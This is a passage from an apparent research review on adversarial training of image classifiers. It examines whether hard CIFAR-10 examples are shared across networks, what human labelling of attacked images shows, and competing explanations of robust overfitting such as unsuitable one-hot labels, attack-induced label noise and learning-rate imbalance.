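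However, the networks alone cannot produce a shared order of learning examples. Hacohen and colleagues trained 100 convolutional networks on artificial images of striped patches, in 12 overlapping classes that differed in colour and angle. The networks learned the task, but the order varied between runs. They had the same design and training recipe, so agreement must also require some structure in natural images that the striped patches lack.

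Agreement between networks therefore does not necessarily show that the difficulty lies in the data. In these experiments, neither the dataset nor the type of learner alone determined the learning order. None of the experiments used adversarial training, but Dong, Liu and Shang accept the same explanation for it. In their main text, they describe learning stability as reflecting an example's intrinsic hardness, while in their appendix they follow Hacohen and colleagues in attributing the learning order to the coupling between networks and benchmark datasets.

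### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

"Intrinsic" difficulty could mean at least three things, which differ in what one must know to predict whether an example is hard:

- **The image and label alone.** The photograph is blurred, shows two objects or has the wrong label, and would be hard in any dataset.
- **The example relative to its dataset.** A seaplane is hard because few other seaplanes are present, and would become easy if there were hundreds.
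- **The pairing of data with learners.** The image is hard for convolutional networks trained and attacked in a certain way, but might be easy for another kind of learner.

Kwok and colleagues favour the broadest of these. They write that an example's difficulty "cannot be defined independently", because it depends on the other training data, the model's built-in tendencies and the training algorithm. They studied clean training, but an adversarial difficulty score also depends on the attack.

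These meanings lead to different predictions:

| Observation | Image and label alone | Relative to the dataset | Pairing with learners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very different learners, same training set | Same order | Same order | Different orders |
| Same learner, random subsets | Same order | Nearly the same order | Nearly the same order |
| Same learner, many more images like the hard one | Stays hard | Becomes easier | May become easier |
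| Same learner, new budget or type of attack | Same order | Same order | Order may change |
| People label the images | Hard for people | Often easy for people | Often easy for people |

The AdaBoost result counts against the first two meanings, at least for ordinary training. A full test under attack would need adversarially trained learners as different as vision transformers, networks without convolutions and boosted decision trees. Baldock and colleagues expected ResNet-18 and VGG-16 to agree more with each other than with a network without convolutions, because both are convolutional. Adding more ResNets to a comparison therefore does little to test whether the data explain the agreement.

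Retraining on random subsets doesn't test whether some examples are hard because they are rare. The networks that Hacohen and colleagues trained on separate parts of a dataset still shared a learning order, but a kind of picture that makes up one in 500 of the whole set also makes up about one in 500 of each part. To test whether rarity is the cause, researchers would have to change the proportions, for example by adding several hundred pictures of seaplanes and checking whether the original ones move down the difficulty ranking.

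Hacohen and colleagues found that the same example can be easy in one dataset and hard in another. An example's image and label therefore can't fully explain its difficulty, but the finding is consistent with either of the other two meanings.

Correcting labels only tests whether a wrong label made an image hard. If a corrected image drops sharply in every network's difficulty ranking, the label was the problem. If it stays near the top, the difficulty must come from the picture or its relation to the learner. Neither result would distinguish between the three meanings, because all three allow for bad labels.

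Dong, Xu and colleagues give an extreme example of difficulty that depends on the training method and the budget. They gave every CIFAR-10 training image a random label and trained a WRN-28-10 with a budget of 8/255. PGD-AT could not fit these labels at all, while TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the attacked training images. PGD-AT did fit them at a budget of 1/255, but failed at 2/255 and above. This result concerns the difficulty of a whole dataset rather than which of its examples are harder than others.

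### Predicting which images an unseen network will get wrong

If difficulty carries over between networks, we should be able to predict which images are easy to attack in a network without examining it. Raina and Gales tried this with four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They called an image attackable if the fast gradient sign method could change the network's prediction with a perturbation below 0.05 (about 13/255 if pixel values run from 0 to 1), and robust if this took a perturbation above 0.39.

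They trained small detectors on the internal representations of a VGG-19, a ResNeXt and a DenseNet, averaged the detectors' outputs, and tested the result on a WRN-28-10 that was not used to train the detectors. For comparison, they also ranked images by the confidence of the first three networks and by the WRN's own confidence.

The F1 score combines precision (the share of flagged images that are attackable) with recall (the share of attackable images that the detector flags). It runs from 0 to 1, and each value below comes from the best cutoff.

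| Images to find | Dataset | Detector | Confidence of the three known networks | Confidence of the WRN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackable in the WRN | CIFAR-10 | 0.683 | 0.681 | 0.693 |
| Attackable in the WRN | CIFAR-100 | 0.874 | 0.851 | 0.845 |
| Attackable in all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.660 |
| Attackable in all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.831 | 0.827 | 0.792 |
| Robust in all four | CIFAR-10 | 0.251 | 0.090 | 0.030 |
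| Robust in all four | CIFAR-100 | 0.565 | 0.074 | 0.026 |
| Attackable in the WRN only | CIFAR-10 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Attackable in the WRN only | CIFAR-100 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |

F1 depends on how common attackable images are, so the high scores are less impressive than they look. If a share p of the images is attackable, a detector that flags every image has a precision of p and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 2p/(1 + p). If half the images are attackable, that is 0.67. The F1 of 0.683 for CIFAR-10 could therefore come from a nearly useless detector or quite a good one, depending on p, which can't be determined from F1 alone.

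The comparison between columns is safer. For attackable images, the detector scored at most 0.04 higher than the known networks' confidence on clean images, so ordinary uncertainty predicts much of what carries over. The detector did much better at finding images that were robust in all four networks, though its score on CIFAR-10 was still low.

The last two rows also give a rough sign of agreement between the networks. The best cutoff can't do worse than flagging every image, so an F1 of 0.006 means that at most about 0.3% of the CIFAR-10 test images were attackable in the WRN but in none of the other three networks. If an independent random half of the images were attackable in each network, the figure would be about 6%. The sign is only rough because the figure could also be small if one of the other three networks were very vulnerable.

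The study supports the claim that attackability carries over between convolutional networks. It cannot show that the data alone are responsible, because all four networks are convolutional and none appears to have been adversarially trained.

### Human judgements of attacked images

People learn very differently from neural networks, so their mistakes are a better test of whether the difficulty lies in the data. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a large Wide ResNet that classified 73.71% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and GPT-4, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images, then each labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images the network got wrong, rating their confidence in every answer as high or low. Afterwards, the three people labelled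 the clean versions.

The team counted an attacked image as valid if at least two of the four people gave the correct label, or if one gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid. For 39% of the invalid images, most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network, and the attack had often produced a clear picture of the wrong class. The rest showed no clear object.

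About 7% of the test set therefore became unrecognisable or misleading within the usual budget. For these images, the difficulty is in the attacked picture. They are also the best evidence for Dong, Xu and colleagues' view that a label can be correct for the original photograph but unsuitable for its attacked version. Dong, Xu and colleagues do not claim that the dataset's labels are wrong.

However, the 1,902 valid images make up 72% of the network's failures, so people could still recognise most of the pictures it got wrong. This suggests that most of the difficulty lies in how the network handles them. The comparison favours people, though, because the attack targeted the network's weaknesses and not theirs.

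Difficulty in the original photographs explains only part of the human errors. The three people were right about 64% of the time on the attacked versions, 25% less than on the clean ones. That implies 85% to 89% accuracy on clean images, depending on whether the 25% is a relative fall or a number of percentage points. They had already seen each picture once before judging the clean version, which may have helped.

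The validity rule probably accepts some ambiguous images. Suppose an attacked picture could equally be a cat or a dog, and each of the four raters chooses between the two at random. At least two of them will pick the correct label 69% of the time, which is enough for the image to count as valid.

A more serious gap for the question of shared difficulty is that nobody labelled the 7,371 attacked images that the network classified correctly. Without those labels, we can't tell whether people make more mistakes on the images that the network finds hard. Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would get all 7,371 right, which gave an average human accuracy of 90.46% on the full test set. If people got a tenth of those images wrong, the figure would be about 83%. The paper also acknowledges that three raters from the research team are a small and unusual sample.

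In the same study, Bartoldson and colleagues trained Wide ResNets of different sizes on up to 100 million synthetic images and fitted formulas relating robustness to network size, the amount of data and its quality. The formulas predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. If images were hard only because similar ones were rare, unlimited data should remove the difficulty, so the predicted ceiling suggests that the remaining 10% of images are hard for another reason. But the prediction is a long extrapolation from one family of networks, and its close match with the human figure may be partly luck.

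Their best network, trained on 500 million images, also classified 26 percentage points more of the test set correctly under AutoAttack than the best checkpoint of the ResNet-18 that Dong, Xu and colleagues trained with plain PGD-AT. Many images that are hard for a small network trained on 50,000 images are therefore not hard for every network and dataset. The order of difficulty could still be much the same, because extra data and a larger network might make all the images easier together.

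### Images that look ambiguous or mislabelled

Three groups looked at their hardest training images and described them slightly differently. Dong, Xu and colleagues found them difficult to recognise and thought their labels might be wrong. Liu and colleagues called some ambiguous or even incorrectly labelled, and others merely atypical. Dong, Liu and Shang also found them ambiguous, but concluded after inspecting samples that they were not simply label noise. They noted that only a small fraction of labels in benchmark datasets are wrong. Ordinary training on only the hard images gives reasonable results, which supports their view.

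Such inspections are weak evidence. The viewer knows that the images are supposed to be hard and can see their labels. CIFAR-10 images are only 32 pixels wide, so a random sample would also contain some unclear ones. The nine hard planes that Liu and colleagues show all come from roughly the hardest 0.6% of the training set, or about 300 images, so they may not resemble the rest of the hardest tenth.

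Dong, Liu and Shang also show pictures of attacked images. Their hardest images take on features of the class the network predicts when attacked, while easy images still clearly show the correct class. The pictures were made with an attack budget of 16/255, twice the budget normally used in training, so the effect during training should be weaker.

A fairer test would mix hard images with randomly chosen ones and ask people to label them without seeing the existing labels. CIFAR-10H already provides much of this data for clean images, with about 50 human labels for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. One could rank these images by how much people disagree about them and compare the result with a ranking by adversarial loss. The closer the match, the stronger the case that the difficulty comes from the images rather than the networks. However, the labels describe only clean images, so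 they cannot show which images become misleading under attack.

### Shared hard examples and transferable attacks

The same image can be hard for two networks that have different weaknesses. An attack transfers when a perturbation made against one network also fools another. The correlations of 0.85 and 0.78 do not measure transfer, because each network's adversarial loss comes from an attack on that same network. Raina and Gales likewise searched for the smallest perturbation separately for each network.

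Two networks can agree fully on which images are hard even when an attack on one doesn't affect the other. Suppose network A uses only the left half of each image and network B only the right half, and the two halves of every image give equally strong evidence for its class. The networks then rank all the images identically, so tau is 1. But changing the right half doesn't help an attack on A, and if the attack leaves that half alone, B's answer stays the same.

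Conversely, attacks can transfer perfectly between two classifiers that differ in which images are hard for them. Suppose two linear classifiers each score an image by a weighted sum of two pixel values, with weights (3, 1) in one and (1, 3) in the other. Because all the weights are positive, the worst attack on either classifier lowers both pixels as far as the budget allows, so the same perturbation is worst for both. Now consider two images from the class with positive scores, with pixel values (2, 0) and (0, 2). The first classifier scores them 6 and 2, and the second scores them 2 and 6, so a different image is harder for each classifier.

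To measure transfer on image i, one can compare the damage that A's perturbation does to B with the damage done by B's own:

T(i) = [ L_B(xᵢ + δ_A) − L_B(xᵢ) ] / [ L_B(xᵢ + δ_B) − L_B(xᵢ) ]

Here L_B is B's loss, and δ_A and δ_B are the perturbations found by attacking A and B. T is 1 if A's perturbation harms B as much as B's own does, and 0 if it has no effect. An attacker could use a shared difficulty ranking to choose which image to attack on an unseen network, but a perturbation made on another network would work only if T were high.

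The human study suggests that T might be high when an attack turns a picture of a horse into a convincing picture of another animal. Such a change should mislead almost any competent classifier, and it misled most of the people in that study. When people could still recognise the image, the perturbation may exploit a weakness of one network, and the same image could be equally hard for another network for a different reason.

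## Do shared hard examples cause robust overfitting?

Hard examples seem to contribute to robust overfitting. In most experiments that removed the hardest images from CIFAR-10, accuracy on attacked test images no longer fell late in training. But agreement between networks about which examples are hard is not evidence for this, because networks also agree in settings where nothing overfits. It is also unclear why fitting the hard images does harm. Unsuitable labels may be the reason, but other explanations fit most of the same results.

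### The one-hot-label explanation

Dong, Xu and colleagues attributed the failure to particular training examples or labels instead of the network or the optimiser. Their explanation starts with the training target. With a one-hot label, the loss keeps falling until the network gives the labelled class a probability of 1.

Suppose a photograph of a ship lies near the boundary with planes, and the correct probabilities for its attacked version are 70% ship and 30% plane. A network that outputs these probabilities has a loss of 0.36 against the label "ship". Raising the probability of "ship" to 0.99 cuts the loss to 0.01, so training keeps pushing it up, although 0.99 describes the attacked image less accurately. If the target were the 70–30 split, the loss would be lowest at a ship probability of 0.7.

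Early in training, the network mainly fits easy images, for which one-hot labels are suitable. Later it memorises the hard images' unsuitable labels. Dong, Xu and colleagues argue that this memorisation makes the network less robust on test images.

They offered two pieces of evidence. First, robust overfitting did not occur when the perturbation budget was small. A small perturbation hardly changes what an image shows, so a fully confident label is still appropriate for the image. This result is weak support because the rival explanations also predict it.

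Second, the same examples were hard in different networks. The explanation requires this, but it does not show that fitting those examples causes the decline. If the drop in the learning rate were the whole cause and the hard images were harmless, the same images would still be hard in every run. In ordinary training on clean images, difficulty is also very similar across networks, yet test accuracy usually doesn't fall. To find a cause, researchers have to change which examples the network fits and see whether the decline changes too.

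### Training on easy or hard images alone

Liu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks for 200 epochs on the easiest, the hardest or a random set of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. Under PGD with a budget of 8/255, the networks trained on random images overfitted as usual, but those trained on the easiest images showed no late decline in accuracy on attacked test images. For networks trained on the hardest images, this accuracy stayed close to chance. Training on the hardest 20,000 images of SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, failed in the same way.

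Poor optimisation does not explain the failure. Liu and colleagues trained on the hardest CIFAR-10 images for up to 600 epochs, lowered the learning rate and tried a different optimiser, but test accuracy hardly improved. Training on the hardest images did produce useful networks, without severe overfitting, when the images were clean or perturbed by the one-step FGSM attack. PGD training with budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 6/255 gave intermediate results, and the decline grew with the budget. They ranked the images afresh for each kind of attack and each budget, so the "hardest 10,000" were not the same images throughout.

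They also divided all 50,000 training images into ten groups by difficulty and tracked each group's average loss as a network trained on the full set. Early in training, the loss fell fastest in the easiest group. Late in training, it fell fastest among the harder images, while the error on attacked test images rose.

This timing suggests that hard images cause robust overfitting, but it would look the same if they were harmless. By the middle of training, the easy images already have low loss, so most further improvement must come from the hard ones. The learning rate also drops at epoch 100, which could both speed up the fitting of hard images and cause the decline, without one causing the other.

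### Two theorems about hard examples

Liu and colleagues supported their experiments with two theorems. The first concerns a linear classifier and artificial data in several groups. In group k, the two classes are centred at a distance r_k on either side of the origin, along one fixed direction, with random noise in every dimension. A larger r_k means that the classes are further apart and the examples are easier. The classifier trains on examples from a single group l, and there are many more dimensions than examples. Its expected error on attacked test examples from all groups is, with high probability:

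R = Σ p_k · Φ( r_k · g(r_l) − ε )

Here p_k is the share of test examples from group k, ε is the size of the attack, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The factor g(r_l) measures how well the learned direction lines up with the true one. It rises with r_l, so training on easier examples gives a lower error.

Suppose r is 1 for half the test examples and 3 for the other half, and g is 0.5 after training on hard examples and 0.9 after training on easy ones. Without an attack, the test errors are 19% and 9%, respectively. An attack of size 0.5 raises them to 33% and 18%, so the gap widens from 9 to 15 percentage points.

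Liu and colleagues state as a corollary that the gap always grows with the budget. Under their formula, however, the gap eventually shrinks, because a large enough attack brings both errors close to 100%. In the same example, the gap is 26 points for an attack of size 2 but less than 5 for one of size 4.

The theorem shows that a classifier can learn less from hard examples, but it is a poor model of robust overfitting. It describes the classifier only at the end of training, so it cannot show robust test accuracy rising and then falling. It also assumes that all labels are correct and that examples are hard only because their signal is weak. Liu and colleagues prove that in this setting adversarial training ends at the same direction as ordinary training, so the perturbation budget affects the error only through the attack on the test examples.

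The second theorem covers non-linear networks with two classes, labelled −1 and +1. It concerns the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio between a change in the network's output and the change in the input that produces it. A network with a high constant can change its answer abruptly, which tends to make it easier to attack. For a network with very many weights, the lower bound is approximately:

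Lip(f) ≥ constant × γ × √( nm / (b · c · log(4WJ/γ)) ), where γ = σ² + h² − C

In this formula, n is the number of training examples, m the number of pixel values in each and b the number of weights. The constants c, W and J describe the spread of the data, the range of the weights and the output's sensitivity to them. The quantities that matter most are in γ:

- σ² is the uncertainty of the label given the image. It is 0 if the image settles the label, 0.36 if the label is 90% certain and 1 if it is a coin toss.
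- h measures how far a perturbation within the budget can move the output of a well-trained network. It does not fall as the budget grows.
- C is the network's mean squared error on the attacked training examples.

The bound applies only when γ is positive, so the network must have fitted its training examples closely. As C falls further, γ grows and the network has to be steeper. Hard examples have a larger σ², so the network must be steeper to fit them. This theorem is closer than the other to the one-hot-label explanation, because difficulty here means uncertainty about the right label.

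However, the guaranteed steepness is small. For a ResNet-18 (about 11 million weights) trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images, nm/b is about 2.8. Unless c is very small, the bound is well below 1, so a network could easily meet it without being vulnerable.

Computing the Lipschitz constant of a real network exactly is not feasible, so Liu and colleagues estimated upper bounds instead. These are their values, in units of 10,000:

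| Training budget | Easiest 10,000 images | Random 10,000 images | Hardest 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 5.9 | 29.0 | 72.4 |
| 4/255 | 6.1 | 80.0 | 117.6 |
| 8/255 | 14.5 | 93.6 | 567 |

The estimates follow the order the theorem suggests, and the ratio between those for the hardest and easiest sets rises from 12 to 39 as the budget grows. When the network trained on the whole dataset, its estimate was at first close to the one for easy images and later close to the one for hard images. But the theorem gives a lower bound on the true constants and the table gives upper bounds, so these constants may not follow the same order.

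### Removing the hardest images

To test the role of hard images, Dong, Liu and Shang removed those with the lowest learning stability (the ones whose attacked versions the network classified correctly in the fewest epochs) and trained a new ResNet-18 on the rest. With PGD-AT on CIFAR-10, robust overfitting vanished once they had removed about 30% of the images. With TRADES, it vanished at about 50%. When they instead removed the same number of images at random, robust overfitting remained prominent however many they removed.

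The comparison rules out the smaller number of images as the reason the overfitting stopped. Class balance cannot be the whole reason either. When Dong, Liu and Shang split CIFAR-10 into two halves with equal numbers from each class, training on the more stable half produced almost no decline.

Dong, Xu and colleagues obtained a similar result with Co-teaching, in which two networks train together and each selects low-loss images for the other to train on. With ResNet-18, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell by 0.8 percentage points between the best and final checkpoints, compared with 7.7 without this filtering. Under AutoAttack, it fell by 1.1 points instead of 5.9.

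The studies disagree about whether the hard images are useful before overfitting begins. Liu and colleagues added harder images in steps of 10,000 and found that the network still benefited if training stopped early. Dong, Liu and Shang removed up to 40% of CIFAR-10 and lost less than one percentage point of the best robust accuracy. Removing only the hardest images raised that accuracy.

The choice of test attack may explain the difference. Liu and colleagues' learning curves show errors under PGD, whereas Dong, Liu and Shang relied on AutoAttack for this comparison. When they removed the hardest 20%, training on the full dataset was still about two points better under PGD. It was not clearly better under several other attacks, and the smaller set sometimes did better under AutoAttack. Training on the hard images may therefore have made networks look more robust under PGD than they really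 were.

The effect of removing hard examples also depends on network size. In another experiment, with a training budget of 12/255, removing the hardest 20% helped less as Wide ResNets became deeper, and it harmed a WRN-34-10. Larger networks can apparently learn something useful from images that only hinder smaller ones. This is hard to reconcile with the simplest form of the one-hot-label explanation, since a label that is wrong for an attacked image should be wrong for a network of any size. However, the experiment measured the best robust accuracy, not the decline after it.

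### What else changes when hard images are removed

An easy subset is also less varied, as Liu and colleagues' sample pictures suggest. A network can fit thousands of similar images early and then has little left to memorise. A set of 10,000 atypical images includes few of each kind, so a network trained on them may fail on test images because it has seen nothing similar. Both outcomes could occur even if every label were suitable.

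Randomly removing images controls for the size of the dataset but not its variety. A fairer experiment would compare easy and hard subsets in which each image has about the same number of close neighbours. Neither Liu and colleagues nor Dong, Liu and Shang made this comparison.

The studies' measure of difficulty is another problem, because an image that the network fits only after the learning rate drops gets a low learning stability score. Removing the low-scoring images therefore removes much of what the network would have fitted while robust accuracy declined. The experiment suggests that late fitting is involved in robust overfitting, but it doesn't show whether late fitting does harm because the labels are unsuitable, because the images are rare or for some other reason.

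### The case against low-loss examples

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that attacked images cause robust overfitting when they have become too easy for the network. They trained an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255 and left out images whose adversarial losses fell in chosen ranges. Leaving out low-loss images from the start of training prevented robust overfitting, but leaving out high-loss images at about epoch 100, just before overfitting would normally begin, did not.

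Much of the conflict disappears when the low-loss images are split by whether their losses became low before or after the learning rate dropped. Yu and colleagues made this split and found that the second group caused most of the overfitting. The network had not yet fitted these images well at epoch 100 and fitted them late, which is also how Liu and colleagues describe hard examples. Many of them would count as hard by a score averaged over the whole run, even though their losses are low at the end of training.

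"Low" loss also includes images the network is far from confident about. In the training method that Yu and colleagues built on this finding, the threshold for CIFAR-10 is a loss of 1.5, which means a probability of just 22% for the correct class. The method keeps the network from fitting images much more closely than that. Leaving out an image whenever its loss falls below a threshold has a similar effect, because the network stops training on it before reaching full confidence. The one-hot-label explanation therefore also predicts that leaving out low-loss images should help.

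The results for high-loss images are harder to reconcile. Dong, Liu and Shang stopped the decline by removing low-stability images, and Co-teaching nearly stopped it by filtering out high-loss ones, but Yu and colleagues removed high-loss images without stopping it. One possible reason is timing, since Dong, Liu and Shang removed their images before training began. The choice of score may also matter, because a cutoff on the loss at one epoch can miss images of middling loss that the network is about to memorise, and the share of images removed depends on the cutoff. An experiment that removed equal numbers of images by each score, both before and during training, would show which difference matters.

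Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, called the two explanations conflicting and tested whether the remedies based on them add up. One remedy, from Dong, Xu and colleagues, penalises overconfident predictions. The other, from Yu and colleagues, perturbs the network's weights to raise the loss on low-loss images. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under 20-step PGD was as follows:

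| Training method | Best checkpoint | Last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| PGD-AT | 52.6% | 45.1% |
| With the confidence penalty | 55.7% | 54.2% |
| With the weight perturbation | 58.2% | 57.5% |
| With both | 58.5% | 57.7% |

Adding the confidence penalty to the weight perturbation hardly helped. This would be expected if both remedies interrupt the same process, but each had already removed most of the decline by itself, so any further gain from combining them would have been small even if the causes were separate.

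With the confidence penalty, robust accuracy on SVHN still fell by 9.0 points, about as much as under plain PGD-AT, whereas the weight perturbation limited the fall to 3.3 points. Hameed and Buesser explained that the network had confidently fitted the training images before the penalty took effect. Dong, Xu and colleagues had reduced the decline on SVHN to 0.7 points with a different training schedule, so the penalty probably failed because of its timing, and this failure is not good evidence against their explanation.

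### Label noise created by the attack

Dong, Liu and Shang later developed the idea of unsuitable labels into a theory in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021). They pointed out that an attack can change the probability of each class, but adversarial training keeps the clean image's label. Suppose perturbing many similar images lowers the true probability of the labelled class from 100% to 90%. If people relabelled the attacked images, about one in ten would get a different label, so the original labels are equivalent to labels with 10% noise.

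For the ideal case in which the attacker uses the true class probabilities, they proved a lower bound on this noise:

noise ≥ (ε/2)(1 − q)(σ_m/L) − (ε²/4)σ_M − √( log(2/δ) / (2N) )

Here q is the average probability of the correct label on the clean images, and N is the number of images. L limits how steeply the true probabilities change, σ_m and σ_M are their smallest and largest curvatures, and the bound holds with probability 1 − δ. For small budgets, the guaranteed noise grows with ε and is larger when the clean images are more ambiguous. For large budgets, the subtracted ε² term outweighs the others and the bound becomes uninformative, so it can't predict how overfitting changes there.

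Earlier work had shown that noisy labels harm robustness. In *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020), Sanyal and colleagues deliberately mislabeled some training images. As the share of wrong labels grew, error under attack rose sharply, while ordinary test error rose much more slowly.

Dong, Liu and Shang also ran an experiment that separates the effect of the attacked images from the effect of an attacker that adapts during training. They used an adversarially trained network to perturb 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a WRN-28-5 on this fixed set without further attacks. With a perturbation budget of 16/255, the WRN-28-5 clearly overfitted. It did not overfit when trained on the unperturbed images, or on images with random noise as large as 80/255. The overfitting therefore depends on the perturbation being adversarial, as one would expect if the attack makes the labels less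 suitable. But adversarial perturbations also add faint features of other classes, so the experiment does not establish that unsuitable labels cause the overfitting.

In ordinary training, label noise is also known to produce epoch-wise double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again. Dong, Liu and Shang looked for this effect by running adversarial training far longer than usual. The error of a WRN-28-5 on attacked test images fell again after 1,000 epochs. A medium-sized network showed only the fall and rise, and a small one only a fall. The second fall complicates the claim that memorising hard examples is harmful, because a network that keeps training has presumably not forgotten them.

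### An imbalance between training and attack

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, attributed robust overfitting mainly to the training procedure. They treated adversarial training as a game between a trainer, which updates the weights, and an attacker, which updates the images. In their runs with a constant learning rate, the two stayed in balance and robust accuracy did not decline. Whenever they cut the learning rate, overfitting began immediately, and larger cuts made it worse. They argued that a smaller learning rate lets the trainer fit fine local detail and so overpower the attacker.

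Their mechanism depends on non-robust features, which are patterns that help to predict the class but that a small perturbation can change. Suppose an attack adds a faint dog-like texture to a training picture of a cat:

1. Before the cut, the network calls the attacked picture a dog.
2. After the cut, the network memorises the picture as a cat, and so learns to associate the dog-like texture with cats.
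3. At test time, an attacker can strengthen this texture in a picture of a dog, which already contains it, and the network answers "cat".

Wang and colleagues tested each part of this mechanism. They collected attacked training images that the network had misclassified at epoch 60. Later checkpoints classified most of these images correctly if the learning rate had been cut, but fewer than 25% if it had not. The mechanism also predicts that if attacked training cats were often mistaken for dogs before the cut, more attacked test dogs will be mistaken for cats afterwards. Across pairs of classes, the correlation between these two kinds of error grew steadily after the cut and stayed near zero without one.

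This reversal between classes is specific enough to be good evidence, since unsuitable labels alone would not obviously produce it. The two explanations are compatible, though. In the example, the harm still comes from memorising the label "cat" for a picture that the attack has made more dog-like, and Wang and colleagues themselves say that changing the labels of attacked images can help avoid the false association.

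The two groups disagree more sharply about the learning rate. Wang and colleagues found no decline in robust accuracy unless the learning rate was cut, but Dong, Liu and Shang observed overfitting at a fixed learning rate. The conflict may come from the length of training or the size of the network, since a WRN-28-5 trained for more than 1,000 epochs has much more opportunity to memorise. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that gentler schedules only delay overfitting. So a sudden cut is probably not necessary for overfitting, but it makes the decline start sooner and more abruptly.

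They also varied the strength of the attack during training. Overfitting became more severe up to a budget of about 10/255, then less severe up to 20/255. This decrease is compatible with the label explanation, even though larger perturbations should make labels less suitable, because a network that cannot fit the training images under a very strong attack doesn't memorise their labels either. Strengthening the attack after the learning rate drops also reduced overfitting, but this result doesn't decide between the explanations, because the stronger attack both restores the balance and makes hard images harder to memorise.

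### Uneven vulnerability

Li and Spratling (2023), in *Improved Adversarial Training Through Adaptive Instance-wise Loss Smoothing*, found a case where giving hard examples extra attention helped, which suggests that fitting them isn't always harmful. They defined an image's vulnerability as the amount by which an attack raises its loss. During adversarial training, the most vulnerable tenth of the training images became more vulnerable, even as the average adversarial loss fell.

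They then fine-tuned a trained ResNet-18 for ten epochs with an extra penalty on the most vulnerable tenth of each batch. The penalty was the squared difference between the network's logits for the attacked and clean versions of an image. Robust accuracy on test images was 56.0%, compared with 51.8% for ordinary adversarial training. The attack raised the loss by at least 1 on 0.1% of training images, instead of 12.4%.

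This does not contradict the studies that removed hard images. The penalty is low whenever the network gives the same answer before and after the attack, even if that answer is wrong, so it doesn't push the network to memorise a one-hot label. Vulnerable images also differ slightly from hard ones. If a network confidently misclassifies a clean image, the adversarial loss is high, but the attack may add little to it. Li and Spratling note that overfitting could happen without uneven vulnerability, because a very large network could fit every attacked training image and still do badly on test images.

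### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Three possible causes remain: unsuitable labels, a trainer that has become too strong for the attacker, and a shortage of images similar to the hard ones. They overlap, but they lead to different expectations in some experiments:

| Experiment | Unsuitable labels | Trainer too strong | Too few similar images | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the learning rate constant | Decline comes later | Little or no decline | Decline comes later | Wang and colleagues found none; Dong, Liu and Shang found one |
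| Ordinary training on a fixed set of attacked images | Decline | No attacker to overpower | Decline possible | Decline at 16/255 |
| Give only the hard images more suitable labels | Decline shrinks | Shrinks only if the images become harder to memorise | Decline remains | Not tested in these studies |
| Add many correctly labelled images similar to the hard ones | Decline remains | Decline probably remains | Decline shrinks | Not tested in these studies |

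The experiment with more suitable labels would most directly test Dong, Xu and colleagues' explanation, but it needs a careful control. Any target below full confidence puts less pressure on the network to memorise an image, so softer labels could reduce overfitting even if the original labels were suitable.

One solution would be to ask people to label the attacked versions of the hard images and train a network with the spread of their answers as targets. A second network would train on the same images, but with the amounts of uncertainty shuffled among images of the same class and similar difficulty. If the matched targets reduced the decline much more than the shuffled ones, that would be strong evidence that the original labels were unsuitable for particular images. If both worked equally well, the benefit would come from limiting the network's confidence in general. The attacked images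 would change as the network trained, so people would have to label them at several checkpoints.

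## Can one network's ranking guide the training of another?

Producing a difficulty ranking requires a training run. If the ranking carries over between architectures, a small network could identify the hard examples once for every later network. The available experiments suggest that a ranking from another network is useful. How the hard examples are used in training matters more than which network identified them, and some treatments look effective only against a weak attack.

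### The cost of imperfect agreement

At the training speeds Liu and colleagues reported, ranking the images with a ResNet-18 would add about 25% to the training time of one WRN-34-10 run, or 2.5% to the total for ten runs that shared the ranking.

Suppose one removes the 5,000 CIFAR-10 images that a ResNet-18 finds hardest, then trains a WRN-28-10 on the rest. If the two networks' rankings agree with a tau of 0.78, about 1,200 of the removed images would not be among the WRN's own hardest 5,000. Under the normal model, about 1,000 of these would be in the WRN's next hardest tenth, and fewer than 200 would be outside its hardest fifth. If two WRN runs with different seeds had a tau of 0.85, using one run's ranking for the other would still misplace about 800 images, so changing the architecture adds only about 400.

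The loss of accuracy from using another network's ranking should also be small. When Lee and colleagues removed the hardest tenth of the images, the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 rose by 0.8 percentage points. If the gain is proportional to the number of the network's own hardest images removed, using a list that misses 24% of them would reduce the gain by about 0.2 points. Detecting such a small difference would take several runs.

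A large network can also rank the images during its own training. Lee and colleagues counted each image's errors over the first 90 epochs of a run and used the counts for the remaining 20. A ranking from another network is therefore most useful when the ranking is needed before training starts, for example to decide which images to remove.

### Experiments with borrowed rankings

Dong, Liu and Shang came closest to testing whether a ranking transfers between architectures. They removed the hardest 20% of images, apparently using a ranking averaged over ten ResNet-18 runs. This helped shallower Wide ResNets but harmed a WRN-34-10, more likely because the larger network could learn from images that hindered the others. The ranking may instead have suited the WRN-34-10 poorly, but by the overlap estimate, few images would be far out of place. A run with the WRN-34-10's own ranking would show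 which explanation is right.

Lee and colleagues borrowed difficulty scores for a method that softens the labels of hard images. One set, the C-scores, came from ordinary training without attacks. C-scores estimate how often networks classify an image correctly when it is left out of their training set. The table gives the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 on CIFAR-10 with each score, measured with A3 (adaptive auto attack), a strong attack different from standard AutoAttack.

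| Difficulty score | PGD-AT | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| None (no softening) | 51.8% | 54.1% |
| Borrowed C-score | 52.9% | 54.7% |
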